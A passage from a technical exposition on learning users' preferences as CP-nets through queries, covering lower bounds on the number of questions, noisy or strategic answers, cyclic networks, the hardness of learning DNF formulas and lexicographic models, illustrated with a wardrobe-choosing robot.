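With 1,000 attributes, 3,984 of the 4,060 questions concern things Susan does not care about, such as the airline and the seat, and she answers "no" to every one of those. At ten seconds per question, answering all 4,060 would take her more than 11 hours, while the 46 questions that accompany the corrections would take less than eight minutes.

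A better algorithm could not avoid this, because the user might have no preferences, a case that Alanazi and colleagues raise. Suppose the program asks about every attribute except the hat, and the user always answers "no". Those answers fit both the empty network and a network whose only row ranks a large hat above a small one. The program has to ask about the hat to tell the two apart, and the same is true of every other attribute.

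Questions about pairs that differ in several attributes would not help. In the network with one row, only changing the hat can improve an outfit, so if two outfits have different shoes, neither dominates the other. The answer is "no" for both networks.

The program therefore needs at least n questions to learn a network of size 0, so it cannot be attribute-efficient. The excess questions are all due to irrelevant attributes. If the user has a preference about every attribute, her network has at least n rows, and n questions are not many for a network of that size.

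### When to wait and when to ask

Waiting for corrections works well when there are many attributes, most of them irrelevant, and the user chooses often and can easily undo a mistake. This is true of Susan and her robot. If it lays out the wrong shirt, she loses a few seconds, and her correction leads the robot to ask about something that matters to her.

Systematic questions suit a choice that has few attributes, most of which matter, and where a wrong choice would be serious. For example, a patient who chooses a treatment only once cannot try a decision aid's recommendation and then correct the aid. With ten attributes and a complete tree, the program needs at most 20 + 9 × 4 = 56 questions. If attributes may have two parents, the construction with binary digits gives ten contexts, and the limit rises to 100 + 17 × 4 = 168.

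A designer can also shorten the list of attributes before the questions begin. If the designer could cut the 1,000 flight attributes to 20 without losing any of the four that matter, the bound would fall from 4,060 to 110 questions. But the program will never ask about an attribute the designer wrongly removed.

A program that only asks comparison questions also has to assume a limit k on the number of parents, or it cannot tell when to stop. The preference might reverse in a context it has not tried, however many others have produced the same answer. Without a limit, it may have to ask about every swap, which for 20 attributes means 10,485,760 questions even if the network is complete. Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm for acyclic networks does not need k in advance, because an equivalence query reveals any parent still missing.

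If the assumed limit is too low, the program can finish with a wrong network. Suppose it assumes at most two parents for the customer who wants a control panel only on a machine with ten particular extras. It asks her about the panel on about 60 random machines, roughly the number k = 2 requires. Only one machine in 1,024 has all ten extras, so there is a 94 per cent chance that she declines the panel every time. The program then concludes that she never wants a panel, and the mistake will go undetected until she orders one.

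## The fewest questions that could suffice

The comparison-question algorithm of Alanazi and colleagues may ask 135 questions to learn a complete tree network with 20 attributes. Whether that is too many depends on how many the best possible algorithm would need. Two measures from learning theory, the VC dimension and the teaching dimension, give lower limits on that number. Unless stated otherwise, every network below is acyclic and complete, and every question is about a swap.

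### A wardrobe with four questions

Suppose Susan chooses only a jacket (black or white) and a shirt (red or white). A program can ask her about four swaps.

| Question | Which does she prefer? | Worn with |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | black or white jacket | red shirt |
| 2 | black or white jacket | white shirt |
| 3 | red or white shirt | black jacket |
| 4 | red or white shirt | white jacket |

Her answers can form 16 patterns, and 12 of these fit an acyclic network. In four of the 12 networks neither garment depends on the other, in four the shirt depends on the jacket, and in four the jacket depends on the shirt. In the remaining four patterns each garment would depend on the other, which is a cycle.

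A class of networks shatters a set of questions if every possible pattern of answers to them fits some network in the class. The 12 networks shatter Questions 1, 3 and 4, because the networks in which the jacket is the shirt's parent together produce all eight patterns. They do not shatter all four questions. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set it shatters, which is 3 here.

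Suppose a teacher knows Susan's network and shows a learner questions with Susan's answers, using as few as possible to rule out every other network in the class. The teaching dimension is the number of answers the teacher needs for the network that requires the most.

If Susan's shirt depends on her jacket, three answers are enough. Her answers to Questions 3 and 4 differ, so the jacket is a parent of the shirt. The shirt then cannot be a parent of the jacket, and one answer about jackets completes the network. If neither garment depends on the other, the teacher needs all four answers, so the teaching dimension is 4. Without Question 4, for example, it would still be possible that Susan prefers the other shirt with a white jacket.

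The simplest preferences take the most answers to establish, because the teacher has to rule out every dependence that might exist. In Alanazi and colleagues' examples with three attributes and 12 swaps, a network with all three possible arrows takes 7 answers, one with two arrows takes 9, one with a single arrow takes 10, and one with no arrows takes all 12.

### What the two measures limit

A program that asks only membership queries cannot safely stop until the answers rule out every network but one. A teacher could use those same answers to teach that network, so in the worst case the program needs at least as many questions as the teaching dimension. It may need more, because it has to choose its questions without knowing the network.

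Maass and Turan (1992), in *Lower Bound Methods and Separation Results for On-Line Learning Models*, proved that a program using both membership and equivalence queries needs a total number of queries at least proportional to the VC dimension in the worst case. Auer and Long (1999), in *Structural Results About On-Line Learning Models with and Without Queries*, showed that this total is at least log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, times the VC dimension.

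The factor is below one because a question about a pair outside the shattered set may reveal the answers for several pairs in it. If every question and counterexample came from the set, each would reveal one answer, and the program would need as many queries as the set has members.

Maass and Turan note that this limit holds even if the program may propose any set of pairs, whether or not a compact CP-net could produce it. The proof that corrections alone are not enough, by contrast, depends on how the program writes its hypotheses. Auer and Long showed that if a program may propose any set of pairs, then even with unlimited computing time, its mistakes and questions together come to at least 0.415 times the mistakes that the best program would make without asking anything. Questions save far more than that in the control panel example, so the saving there depends on requiring a compact CP-net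 as the hypothesis.

### One free answer for each row

The VC dimension of k-bounded CP-nets is at least the largest number of rows such a network can have, (n − k)·2^k + 2^k − 1. To show this, we take a network with that many rows and choose one swap for each row. Each row can favour either value regardless of the other rows, so every pattern of answers to these swaps fits some network with the same arrows.

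With no limit on parents, this comes to 2^n − 1, and Alanazi and colleagues prove that the VC dimension cannot be higher. If each outcome is a dot and each swap is a line between two dots, any 2^n lines between the 2^n dots must include a closed loop. One pattern of answers makes every outcome around the loop better than the one before it. No consistent network fits that pattern, because the user would have to prefer an outcome to itself. The four swaps in the two-garment wardrobe form such a loop.

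For swaps, the lower bound holds without the factor of 0.415. Suppose the program already knows all the arrows in the largest network and only has to fill in the tables. Each swap falls under exactly one row, so the answer to a question about it settles at most one row. An adversary can also make every counterexample a swap that settles only one row. The program therefore needs at least as many queries as there are rows.

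The teaching dimension depends on how many answers a teacher needs to rule out parents. In a tree, the teacher can use two opposite contexts to show that an attribute has no parent, so the teaching dimension is 2n. With a larger k, each attribute needs a universal set of contexts, plus at most one further answer for each arrow. With no limit on parents, the teacher may have to show all n·2^(n−1) swaps.

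If the networks may be incomplete, the VC dimension stays the same but these teaching dimensions double, to 4n for trees. The teacher then has to show some answers in both directions.

### The limits for 20 attributes

| Most parents per attribute | VC dimension | 0.415 times that figure, rounded up | Teaching dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 39 | 17 | 40 |
| 2 | at least 75 | 32 | between 160 and 197 |
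| no limit | 1,048,575 | 435,198 | 10,485,760 |

In the second row, 160 is 20 attributes times eight contexts each. Eight is the fewest contexts that cover all four combinations of every pair of the other 19 attributes. The network can have at most 37 arrows, and adding these to 160 gives the upper figure of 197.

If the user's network has no arrows, the tree algorithm asks exactly 40 questions. That equals the teaching dimension, so no algorithm can guarantee fewer. If the network has the maximum of 19 arrows, the algorithm may ask 135 questions, which is 95 more than the teaching dimension.

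Most of that gap exists because the lower limit is weak. The arrows of a tree network with n attributes can be drawn in (n + 1)^(n−1) ways, and each attribute has two possible tables, so there are 2^n·(n + 1)^(n−1) networks. For two attributes, these are the 12 networks in the small wardrobe. For any yes-or-no question, one of the two answers leaves at least half of the remaining candidates, so with 20 attributes any algorithm needs at least 104 questions for some network. In the worst case, then, the tree algorithm asks at most 31 more questions than the best possible algorithm.

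### Why parents cost more than attributes

Adding an attribute to a k-bounded network raises the maximum number of rows by 2^k, while allowing each attribute one more parent nearly doubles it. With 20 attributes and at most two parents each, the maximum is 75 rows. A twenty-first attribute raises it to 79, while allowing a third parent instead raises it to 143.

The number of parents per attribute can affect the query count more than the number of attributes does. For 1,000 attributes with at most two parents each, Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm for acyclic networks never needs more than 25,963 queries, counting both kinds. For 20 attributes with up to 12 parents each, any algorithm restricted to swaps may need at least 36,863.

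Approximate learning does not remove this requirement. Alanazi and colleagues point out that, for a given error and confidence, the number of random examples a PAC learner needs also grows in proportion to the VC dimension. The examples can come from any distribution, including one that spreads the probability over all the rows of a large table, in which case the learner must see most of those rows to predict well.

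### The corrected VC bound

Koriche and Zanuttini gave an earlier lower bound on the VC dimension and used it to argue that their algorithms were "quasi-optimal". Alanazi and colleagues showed that the formula is wrong when attributes can have many parents. For 20 attributes with up to 19 parents each and 190 arrows in total, it gives a VC dimension of at least 5,242,490, five times the true value. The formula divides the 190 arrows among ten attributes with 19 parents each, but an acyclic network with 20 attributes can have only one attribute with 19 parents.

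The older formula still works when there are few parents, and for trees it can give a higher figure than counting rows does. It gives 48 for a tree with 20 attributes and 12 arrows, so the 39 in the table is only a lower limit.

The extra nine come from uncertainty about which attribute is the parent. Koriche and Zanuttini set aside eight attributes as possible parents for the other 12 and choose four questions about each of those 12. Across three of the questions, each possible parent has a different pattern of values, from 000 to 111, and in the fourth, all eight have the value 0. Whatever the four answers are, one of the eight possible parents can explain them. The class therefore shatters all 12 × 4 = 48 questions.

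How far the claim of near-optimality still holds depends on the network. Alanazi and colleagues calculate that the algorithm for acyclic networks exceeds the lower limit by at most e log₂ n plus about 0.585 times the VC dimension, where e is the number of arrows. Their calculation leaves out a further e queries, which makes little difference. Because a swap settles only one row, the VC-dimension term can go, and the table below uses the number of rows as the lower limit.

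| Network | Queries of both kinds, at least | Koriche and Zanuttini's acyclic algorithm, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 20 attributes, no limit on parents | 1,048,575 | 1,049,716 |
| 20 attributes, at most two parents | 75 | 298 |
| 20 attributes, at most one parent | 39 | 154 |

The algorithm uses almost exactly the minimum number of queries when the tables are large, because nearly all its queries go into filling rows. When the tables are small, it spends most of its queries searching for parents and is only guaranteed to stay within about four times the minimum.

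Some of that searching is unavoidable. For trees with 1,000 attributes, counting rows gives a lower limit of 1,999 queries. The older formula gives a VC dimension of at least 6,976, and multiplying this by 0.415 gives a higher limit of 2,896 queries. The algorithm may use 12,989 queries.

### If the program can ask about any pair

Alanazi and colleagues calculated all their values for swaps, and they note that a program might need fewer questions if it could ask about any two outcomes. The teaching dimension can indeed fall. In the two-garment wardrobe, suppose Susan always prefers a black jacket and always prefers a red shirt. A teacher needs four answers about swaps to establish this, but only three if other pairs are allowed:

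- She prefers a black jacket with a red shirt to a white jacket with a white shirt.
- She does not prefer a black jacket with a white shirt to a white jacket with a red shirt.
- She does not prefer a white jacket with a red shirt to a black jacket with a white shirt.

The last two answers show that the network leaves a pair unordered. If either garment depended on the other, the network would rank all four outfits, as the soup and wine network ranks all four meals. So neither depends on the other, and the first answer then gives both preferences.

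Learning the network still takes at least four questions in the worst case, because there are 12 possible networks and three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most eight. For the same reason, learning a tree with 20 attributes still takes at least 104 questions in the worst case, whatever kind of pair the user is asked to compare.

The limit based on the VC dimension also holds when the program can ask about pairs other than swaps. The swaps that a class shatters are still available, so the VC dimension cannot fall. With 20 attributes and no limit on parents, a program that can ask about any pair and propose any hypothesis still needs at least 435,198 queries in the worst case.

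## When answers are wrong, missing or unstable

The tree algorithm of Alanazi and colleagues may ask 135 questions about 20 attributes, and its guarantee depends on every answer being correct. A user with an independent 1 per cent chance of error on each question has about a 26 per cent chance of getting all 135 right. If the chance of error is 10 per cent, that falls to less than one in a million.

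### How one wrong answer creates a false parent

The binary search that identified pants as a parent of the shirt started from two evenings. Susan preferred the red shirt on one and the white shirt on the other. Suppose she misreads the robot's first question.

| | Coat | Hat | Jacket | Pants | Shoes | Does Susan prefer red to white? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second evening (already known) | parka | small | black | white | flats | no |
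| Question 1 | trench | large | black | white | flats | yes (she should have said no) |
| Question 2 | trench | small | black | white | flats | no |

The two questions differ only in the hat, so the robot makes the hat a parent of the shirt. It records that she prefers a red shirt with a large hat and a white shirt with a small one.

The mistake shows up one evening when Susan wears the parka, the large hat, a black jacket, white pants and flats. The robot lays out the red shirt, and she changes it to the white one. The robot now has two contradictory rows for a large hat, so it searches for another parent, starting with Question 1 again. If it reuses its stored answer, it concludes that the coat is also a parent, and it needs another contradiction to identify the pants as one.

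The algorithm never deletes a parent, even a false one. Once the robot has also identified the jacket as a parent, the shirt table has 16 rows instead of four. The finished network can still predict Susan's choices correctly, but the robot needs extra corrections to fill in the table. If a false parent depends on the attribute it was added to, the new arrow also creates a cycle.

A program that asks only comparison questions and allows one parent per attribute may never detect a wrong answer. Suppose the restaurant guest's choice of wine depends only on the soup. She correctly says that she prefers white with fish soup, fruit and a window table, and red with vegetable soup, cake and a corner table. She then wrongly says "white" for vegetable soup, fruit and a window table, so the program rules out the soup as the parent. When it asks about vegetable soup, cake and a window table, she answers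 "red", and the program concludes that her wine depends on the dessert. The rule it has learned is wrong for half of all meals, yet it fits all four of her answers.

### Users who don't know and users who answer wrongly

Alanazi and colleagues study two models of an unreliable user. In both, an adversary picks a set of swaps before the questions begin, and the user answers every swap outside the set correctly. A *limited oracle* says "I don't know" to swaps in the set, like someone who skips questions or doesn't know the items well enough. A *malicious oracle* gives the wrong answer to them, like someone who misunderstands some questions, or who gets annoyed and answers some of them wrongly on purpose.

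The user gives the same answer every time, so repeating a question provides no new information. Alanazi and colleagues defend this assumption by pointing out that repeated questions risk annoying people, and that a program that never repeats a question also gets only one answer to each. The program must identify the network exactly without being given the swaps in the set or their number. The researchers grant that random noise and approximate learning may suit practical applications better, but they chose the stricter goal to find the limits of what is possible.

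A table row with k parents covers 2^(n−1−k) swaps. If the user answers "I don't know" to all of them, no other answer can fill in that row. For example, Susan's row for a white jacket and white pants covers eight swaps, one for each combination of coat, hat and shoes. If she cannot imagine wearing both white garments and answers "I don't know" all eight times, the robot cannot learn which shirt she would want with them.

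With 20 attributes, a row covers 262,144 swaps if its attribute has one parent, 16,384 if it has five, and one if it has 19. Even 262,144 is only one in 40 of all possible swaps, so a user could answer 97.5 per cent of the possible questions correctly and still have a network that no program can identify exactly.

Wrong answers do more damage than missing ones. If the user answers wrongly on exactly half of the swaps a row covers, her answers split evenly between the two preferences, and nothing shows which half is correct.

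### A vote among neighbouring questions

That limit assumes the worst possible placement of the bad answers. If they are spread out, the program can correct them by asking similar questions. Each question about an attribute has n − 1 neighbours, each made by changing one other attribute in the context. Only a change to a parent can reverse the true answer, so at least n − 1 − k of the neighbours have the same true answer as the original. The program asks all of them and takes the majority answer.

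For a tree with 20 attributes, each question has 19 neighbours, and at most one of them changes a parent.

| | User who says "I don't know" | User who answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers allowed among the 19 neighbours | 16 | 7 |
| Votes for the correct answer, at least | 2 | 11 |
| Votes against it, at most | 1 | 8 |

In general, Alanazi and colleagues prove that exact learning succeeds if every question has at most n − 2 − 2k unanswered neighbours, or at most ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋ − k − 1 wrongly answered ones. The first limit is tight here, because a seventeenth missing answer could tie the vote at 1 to 1. The second is slightly stricter than necessary, because the correct answer would still win 10 to 9 with an eighth wrong answer.

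Missing answers take few extra questions to repair because the program needs a vote only when the user says "I don't know". Five such replies add at most 95 questions to the 135. The program can't detect wrong answers, so to guard against them it has to put every question to a vote. This multiplies the total by n − 1, to 2,565 questions. At ten seconds each, the interview takes about seven hours instead of 23 minutes.

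The method also requires n to be greater than 2k + 2. Susan's wardrobe narrowly misses this condition, because it has six attributes (n = 6) and the shirt has two parents (k = 2). Each question about her shirt has five neighbours. Changing the coat, hat or shoes leaves the true answer the same, while changing the jacket or pants reverses it. If she answers correctly, the vote is 3 to 2, so one mistake about the coat, hat or shoes would reverse the result.

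If mistakes are independent and there are 20 attributes, a user who errs on one question in ten would make any given vote come out wrong only about once in 53,000 times. But real gaps in knowledge tend to cluster. A traveller who has never flown with Delta may say "I don't know" to every question about a Delta flight. Of the 19 neighbours of such a question, 18 also describe Delta flights, so the program gets only one answer when it needs three.

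### Learning a network that is nearly right

Other researchers give up exact identification and treat contradictions statistically. Suppose Susan chooses the red shirt on 45 of 50 evenings with black pants and on 6 of 50 with white pants. An exact learner would treat the exceptions as proof of further parents, whereas a statistical learner would calculate that knowing the colour of the pants removes about half of the uncertainty about the shirt, and would add another attribute only if it removed enough of the rest.

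*Online learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from noisy data* (Labernia, Zanuttini and colleagues, 2017) presented the first algorithm for this task. The algorithm scores possible changes to the network with measures from information theory, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to decide when the evidence is strong enough. By this inequality, the average of N independent observations of a quantity confined to an interval of length 1 exceeds the true value by more than √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) with probability at most δ. After 150 observations, for example, the average has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the true value by more than 0.1. According to Alanazi and colleagues, the algorithm aims at a network for a whole group of users, treats each person's departures from it as noise, and provably comes close to it.

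In *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences*, Labernia, Yger and colleagues (2018) developed a method that asks queries and allows for contradictions between users. It treats an attribute as settled once it finds enough swaps that support the attribute's rows. They tested it on synthetic and real databases, as the 2017 team did. Users can contradict each other without anyone making a mistake. If 60 people in a hundred want a red shirt with black pants and 40 want a white one, the group's row puts red first, which is wrong for the 40 even though they answered honestly.

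*Learning CP-net Preferences Online from User Queries* (Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith, 2013) drops the restriction to swaps. Its program first asks for a default preference on each attribute, such as whether a guitar buyer generally prefers gold or red. It then asks about random pairs of guitars that may differ in several attributes, and the buyer may reply that she cannot choose.

For each attribute, the program looks for a table that fits every relevant answer so far. It first tries a table with no parents, then one parent, then two, up to a limit p. A confidence parameter q sets how many relevant answers a set of parents must fit before the program accepts it. In the paper's example, the buyer usually prefers gold but wants red on a light Fender. Neither the body nor the brand alone can explain her answers, so the program eventually accepts both as parents of the colour. If it finds no acceptable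 set for an attribute, it keeps the default, so it always produces a network.

Guerin and colleagues tested the program on random networks, with p = 5 and 30 trials per setting. They counted only pairs that the simulated user's network could order. The table gives the results for networks with as many arrows as attributes.

| Attributes | q | Learned network agrees | Disagrees | Leaves the pair unordered |
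|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 6 | 20 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| 8 | 10 | 77% | 3% | 20% |
| 8 | 20 | 75% | 2% | 23% |
| 12 | 10 | 65% | 2% | 34% |
| 12 | 20 | 42% | 1% | 58% |

The learned networks seldom contradicted the user, but the larger ones often left pairs undecided. With 20 attributes and q = 10, they agreed with the user on 50 to 60 per cent of pairs and disagreed on fewer than 1 per cent. The rest were undecided partly because Guerin and colleagues used a test for ordering pairs that is faster than a full dominance test but more often fails to give an answer. Gathering more evidence by raising q did not always help. The best value was usually between 8 and 14, and Guerin and colleagues suspect overfitting above that.

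Their simulated users always answered consistently, and they left noisy answers to future work. The parameter q protects against too little evidence, but not against wrong evidence. A single wrong answer can mean that no table with the true parents fits the answers. If one answer in ten is wrong, ten answers are all correct only 35 per cent of the time.

### People whose preferences change

All of these methods assume that a person or group has a fixed network to find, but people's preferences are less stable than that. Kamishima and Akaho (2010) noted that when consumers ranked ten kinds of sushi and then rated them, the ratings contradicted the ranking in 68 per cent of cases, although only minutes had passed.

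Moral questions may be harder still. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, examine programs that choose each question in light of earlier answers in order to learn what people think is right when others may be harmed. They argue that such programs commonly make three assumptions:

- The person's preferences are stable and do not depend on the order of the questions.
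- The program's family of models can represent how the person decides.
- The answers contain little noise.

Boestler and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. One patient might have three elderly dependents and five years on the waiting list, and the other no dependents and one year. Participants compared 60 pairs a day for ten days, with six of the pairs repeated in every session. On some of these repeated pairs, 10 to 18 per cent of answers differed from the participant's own majority choice. Participants varied more on pairs they found difficult. Many also weighted the features differently from one session to the next.

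Keswani and colleagues then simulated people who violate the assumptions. Most of their simulated respondents scored each case by adding up weighted features. Two learners chose their questions adaptively. One asked about the pair closest to its current dividing line between "A" and "B", and the other, a Bayesian method, asked about the pair expected to be most informative. A third learner picked pairs at random. The researchers gave each learner up to 50 comparisons, tested its predictions on 1,000 others, and averaged the results over 50 simulated people.

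When a person's preferences changed partway through, how well the learners recovered depended on the number of features and when the change came. With five features, the Bayesian learner recovered well. If, after ten comparisons, the person stopped caring about every feature except the most important one, the Bayesian learner overtook random questioning within about ten more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both adaptive learners often did no better than random questioning for the rest of the interview, and sometimes did worse. They had chosen their early questions to identify preferences the person no longer held.

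Violating the second assumption had a similar effect. Some simulated people used if-then rules that a weighted sum cannot express, and others relied on features that the learner could not observe. The advantage of adaptive questions shrank as the mismatch between these people and the learner's model grew.

The effect of noise depended on its source. When people had fixed weights but sometimes made mistakes on close cases, the Bayesian learner stayed ahead even at high noise levels. But if the weights themselves varied from question to question, adaptive questioning was about as accurate as random questioning at almost every noise level.

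These simulations used numerical scores, so their figures do not transfer to CP-nets. The reason for the failures still applies, because a binary search depends even more on its early answers. After one wrong reply, it discards half the candidates and never asks about them again. Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring the first few answers or giving recent ones more weight, but both fixes require the designer to know in advance that early answers are unstable.

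### Answers given for advantage

A user may also give a wrong answer to earn more money. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) studies economic experiments in which participants know how the program picks its questions and receive money based on their choices. A procedure is incentive compatible if a participant cannot gain by lying.

In one common design, an experimenter called Alice offers Bob either a sure sum or a coin flip for a dollar. She raises the sum until he takes it, then picks one of the questions she has asked at random and pays him what he chose. Suppose the sum rises in steps of ten cents and Bob values the coin flip at 50 cents. If he answers honestly and takes the sure sum at 60 cents, he can expect about 51.7 cents. If he pretends to prefer the coin flip until the offer reaches 90 cents, he can expect about 54.4 cents. He could not gain by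 pretending if the list of questions were fixed, because his answers would not affect the later offers.

Alice has two remedies. Under certain assumptions, she can still infer Bob's true attitude to risk from the sum at which he stops, and so correct for the exaggeration. She can also use a binary search with a payment rule that depends only on his final decision. If she simply paid out his choice in the last question, he could refuse the early offers to drive up the later ones, but Echenique and Prasad show how to design the rule so that answering honestly remains his best strategy. Finding his true value to within a cent then takes about seven halvings.

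Getting honest answers can take many questions in other settings. Echenique and Prasad's general method for learning preferences may need exponentially many. When the task is to learn how likely a person thinks each of n events is, their algorithm needs only on the order of n^(3/2) questions, ignoring logarithmic factors, to learn those beliefs closely and limit the gain from lying to a chosen small amount.

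Susan has little reason to deceive a robot that uses her answers only to dress her. She would have more reason to deceive a shop that used them to set its prices. Wanting to finish a long interview sooner is a weaker reason to answer falsely. In the tree algorithm for 20 attributes, a user who gives the same answer in both contexts for every attribute finishes after 40 questions instead of as many as 135.

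### Checks during the interview

If a binary search ends at a false parent, at least one of the two deciding answers must be wrong, because the two questions differ only in that attribute and have the same true answer. Repeating those two questions for every arrow adds at most 38 questions for a tree with 20 attributes, far fewer than taking a vote on every question. In Susan's case, the robot would have asked Question 1 again before adding the hat.

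Repeating questions also lets the program estimate the error rate. If a user answers wrongly with probability p, independently each time, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A different answer on 18 per cent of repeats therefore suggests an error rate of about 10 per cent. The repeats should come well after the originals, so that she judges again instead of recalling what she said. Repeats will not reveal a misunderstanding that affects her answer every time. To check for one, the program can change an attribute, such as the shoes, in both deciding questions and see whether the difference remains.

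Reversing a question catches other faults. If Susan says she prefers red to white and later, for the same outfit, says she prefers white to red, she may be agreeing out of habit or picking whichever option comes first. A program that allows for incomplete tables already asks about the contexts in both directions, so the check requires no extra questions.

Neither check detects a parent that the program missed because the user's answers happened to agree in the contexts it tested. To look for such errors, the program can ask the user some random comparisons that it doesn't use for learning, and compare the answers with the network's predictions. If the network were wrong on more than 5 per cent of such comparisons, it would have less than a 5 per cent chance of matching reliable answers on 59 of them in a row.

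With an error rate of 10 per cent, even a perfect network would miss about six of the 59 held-out questions, so the program has to compare the number of misses with the error rate. Spreading these questions over the interview helps to separate the causes. Misses mainly among the early answers suggest that the user's preferences changed during the interview. If her repeated answers agree but the network still misses 15 or 20 of the 59 throughout, asking her the same questions more carefully will not help, because the program has probably either overlooked a parent or assumed the wrong form for her preferences.

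## When preferences do not fit an acyclic network

If a network keeps failing to match a user's reliable answers, she may have preferences that no acyclic CP-net can represent. If so, the program needs a different kind of model. The alternatives differ in which preferences they can represent, how hard it is to compare two options with them, and how many answers the program needs to learn them.

### Cycles and ties

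Suppose Susan no longer minds whether she wears black or white, as long as her jacket and pants match. She then prefers each garment in the colour of the other, so each is a parent of the other and the graph has a cycle. In an acyclic network, at least one garment could not depend on the other, so she would have to prefer the same colour for it whatever the colour of the other. Koriche and Zanuttini give the same example, except that she wants the colours to contrast. They credit Goldsmith and colleagues with arguing that acyclic networks cannot capture human preferences even in some simple domains.

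The matching network is consistent: it ranks both matching outfits above both mismatched ones, and doesn't order the outfits within either pair. A cyclic network can also be inconsistent. Suppose Susan wanted her jacket to match her pants but her pants to contrast with her jacket. Starting from all black, she would improve the outfit by changing to white pants, then to a white jacket, then to black pants, then to a black jacket. These changes return her to the all-black outfit, so the network ranks that outfit above itself.

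A cyclic network can also rank a swap that no row covers. Suppose Susan prefers pants that match her jacket, and she prefers a black jacket when her pants are white, but no row compares jackets when her pants are black. Starting from a white jacket and black pants, she improves the outfit at each step by changing to white pants, then to a black jacket, then back to black pants. The network therefore ranks a black jacket above a white one when her pants are black, although no row covers that swap. Koriche and Zanuttini describe learning cyclic networks as challenging even from swaps, because their proofs rely on a row covering every swap that the network ranks.

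The missing row causes the difficulty in this example. If every table is complete and the network is consistent, every swap has a row and no chain can contradict that row. The comparison-question method of Alanazi and colleagues handles each attribute separately, so it would learn Susan's matching rule as easily as an acyclic one. Using the network is harder than learning it, because neither garment comes first and the robot therefore cannot pick an outfit by working from parents to children. Comparing arbitrary outcomes is also PSPACE-complete.

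Indifference causes a different problem, because a membership query cannot distinguish it from incomparability. Whether two outfits are tied or incomparable, Susan would answer "no" when asked if either is better than the other, so she needs a third possible reply, such as "they are equally good". The distinction matters because anything better than one of two equally good outfits is also better than the other, which does not follow if they are incomparable. If Susan is indifferent about coats, hats and shoes, her original evening dress network orders 1,536 pairs of outfits instead of 192, and makes another 224 pairs ties.

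Rows that state indifference can contradict each other even when the graph has no cycle. Suppose Susan is indifferent between black and white jackets, but prefers a red shirt with a black jacket and a white shirt with a white one. A black jacket with a red shirt is then better than a black jacket with a white shirt, which ties with a white jacket and a white shirt. That outfit is better than a white jacket with a red shirt, which ties with the first outfit, so the first outfit would have to be better than itself. Someone might well say "I don't mind which jacket, but the shirt should suit it" without meaning that the jackets are equally good with every shirt.

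### Why compact tables are hard to learn

Representing a user's preferences in a network sometimes requires a very large table. The control panel that depends on ten extras needs 1,024 rows. If a row may leave out parents that make no difference, 11 rows are enough. One row records that the customer wants the panel if she has all ten extras, and each of the others records that she does not want it if a particular extra is missing.

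Koriche and Zanuttini treat such a table as two formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). A DNF formula joins terms with "or", and each term joins conditions with "and". One formula is true when the user prefers to have the panel, and the other is true when she prefers to do without it. The two are never both true, and when both are false she has no preference.

Their proof that these tables are at least as hard to learn as DNF formulas shows how an efficient program for learning compact tables would also learn any unknown DNF formula f. The proof invents a customer who prefers to have the panel whenever f is true of the other extras, and otherwise has no preference. This customer's table consists of f and an empty formula.

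1. When the program asks whether the customer prefers a machine with the panel to the same machine without it, ask whether f is true of that machine's extras and pass on the answer. If the program asks about the pair in reverse, answer "no".
2. When the program proposes a table, propose its first formula as a guess at f.
3. If the guess is wrong, the reply is a set of extras on which the guess and f disagree. Give the program the machine with those extras, with and without the panel, as its counterexample. If the guess is right, stop.

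This takes no more queries than learning the table does, so an efficient method for learning compact tables would also learn DNF formulas efficiently. The proof relies on incomplete tables because, in a complete table, the second formula would have to cover every case in which f is false and could be far longer than f. For example, if the customer wants the panel whenever she has both extras of at least one of ten pairs, f has ten terms, but the second formula would need 1,024.

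In *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries*, Alman, Nadimpalli and colleagues (2025) call DNF learning one of the most notorious problems in their field. Since 1992, the best running time for formulas with k terms over n variables had been polynomial in n and 2^k. They reduced the 2^k factor to roughly 2^√k, so a program can now learn formulas with about (log n)² terms in polynomial time, up from about log n.

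Some restricted formulas are easier to learn. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) lists efficient methods for several kinds, including formulas without negations and decision trees with polynomially many leaves. The condition for wanting the control panel contains no negations, since adding extras never makes the customer stop wanting it.

### Strict priorities

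A lexicographic order ranks options the way a dictionary orders words. The user ranks the attributes by importance, and the most important attribute on which two options differ decides between them. In a conditional lexicographic tree, the importance of the remaining attributes and the preferred value of each can depend on the values of more important ones.

*Learning conditionally lexicographic preference relations* (Booth, Chevaleyre and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a computer buyer who prefers any laptop to any desktop. Among laptops, she considers colour before the disc drive and prefers yellow to black. Among desktops, she considers the drive before colour and prefers black to yellow. She always prefers a drive that can write discs to one that only reads them. The table compares her ranking with that of a buyer who always considers type, colour and drive in that order and prefers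 yellow for both types.

| Rank | Lexicographic order | Conditional tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellow laptop, writer | yellow laptop, writer |
| 2 | yellow laptop, reader | yellow laptop, reader |
| 3 | black laptop, writer | black laptop, writer |
| 4 | black laptop, reader | black laptop, reader |
| 5 | yellow desktop, writer | black desktop, writer |
| 6 | yellow desktop, reader | yellow desktop, writer |
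| 7 | black desktop, writer | black desktop, reader |
| 8 | black desktop, reader | yellow desktop, reader |

Both models rank every pair of computers, although a tree does so only if every attribute appears on every branch and every row orders all the values (*An extended Knowledge Compilation Map*, 2021). Comparing two computers takes at most one step per attribute. But neither model allows trade-offs, so the worst laptop beats the best desktop.

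Swap questions cannot show which of two attributes matters more, because the options differ in only one attribute. To find out whether type matters more than colour, a program can ask the buyer to choose between a black laptop and a yellow desktop with the same drive. With 20 attributes, it can find the preferred values with 20 swap questions and then sort the attributes by importance with at most 69 of these two-attribute questions. Booth and colleagues' method needs about as many questions, but it compares half of the remaining attributes with the other half, so the two options can differ in every attribute.

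They worked out formulas for the number of questions needed for six classes of lexicographic preference. The table gives the values for 20 two-valued attributes and how hard it is to find a model that fits a given set of comparisons.

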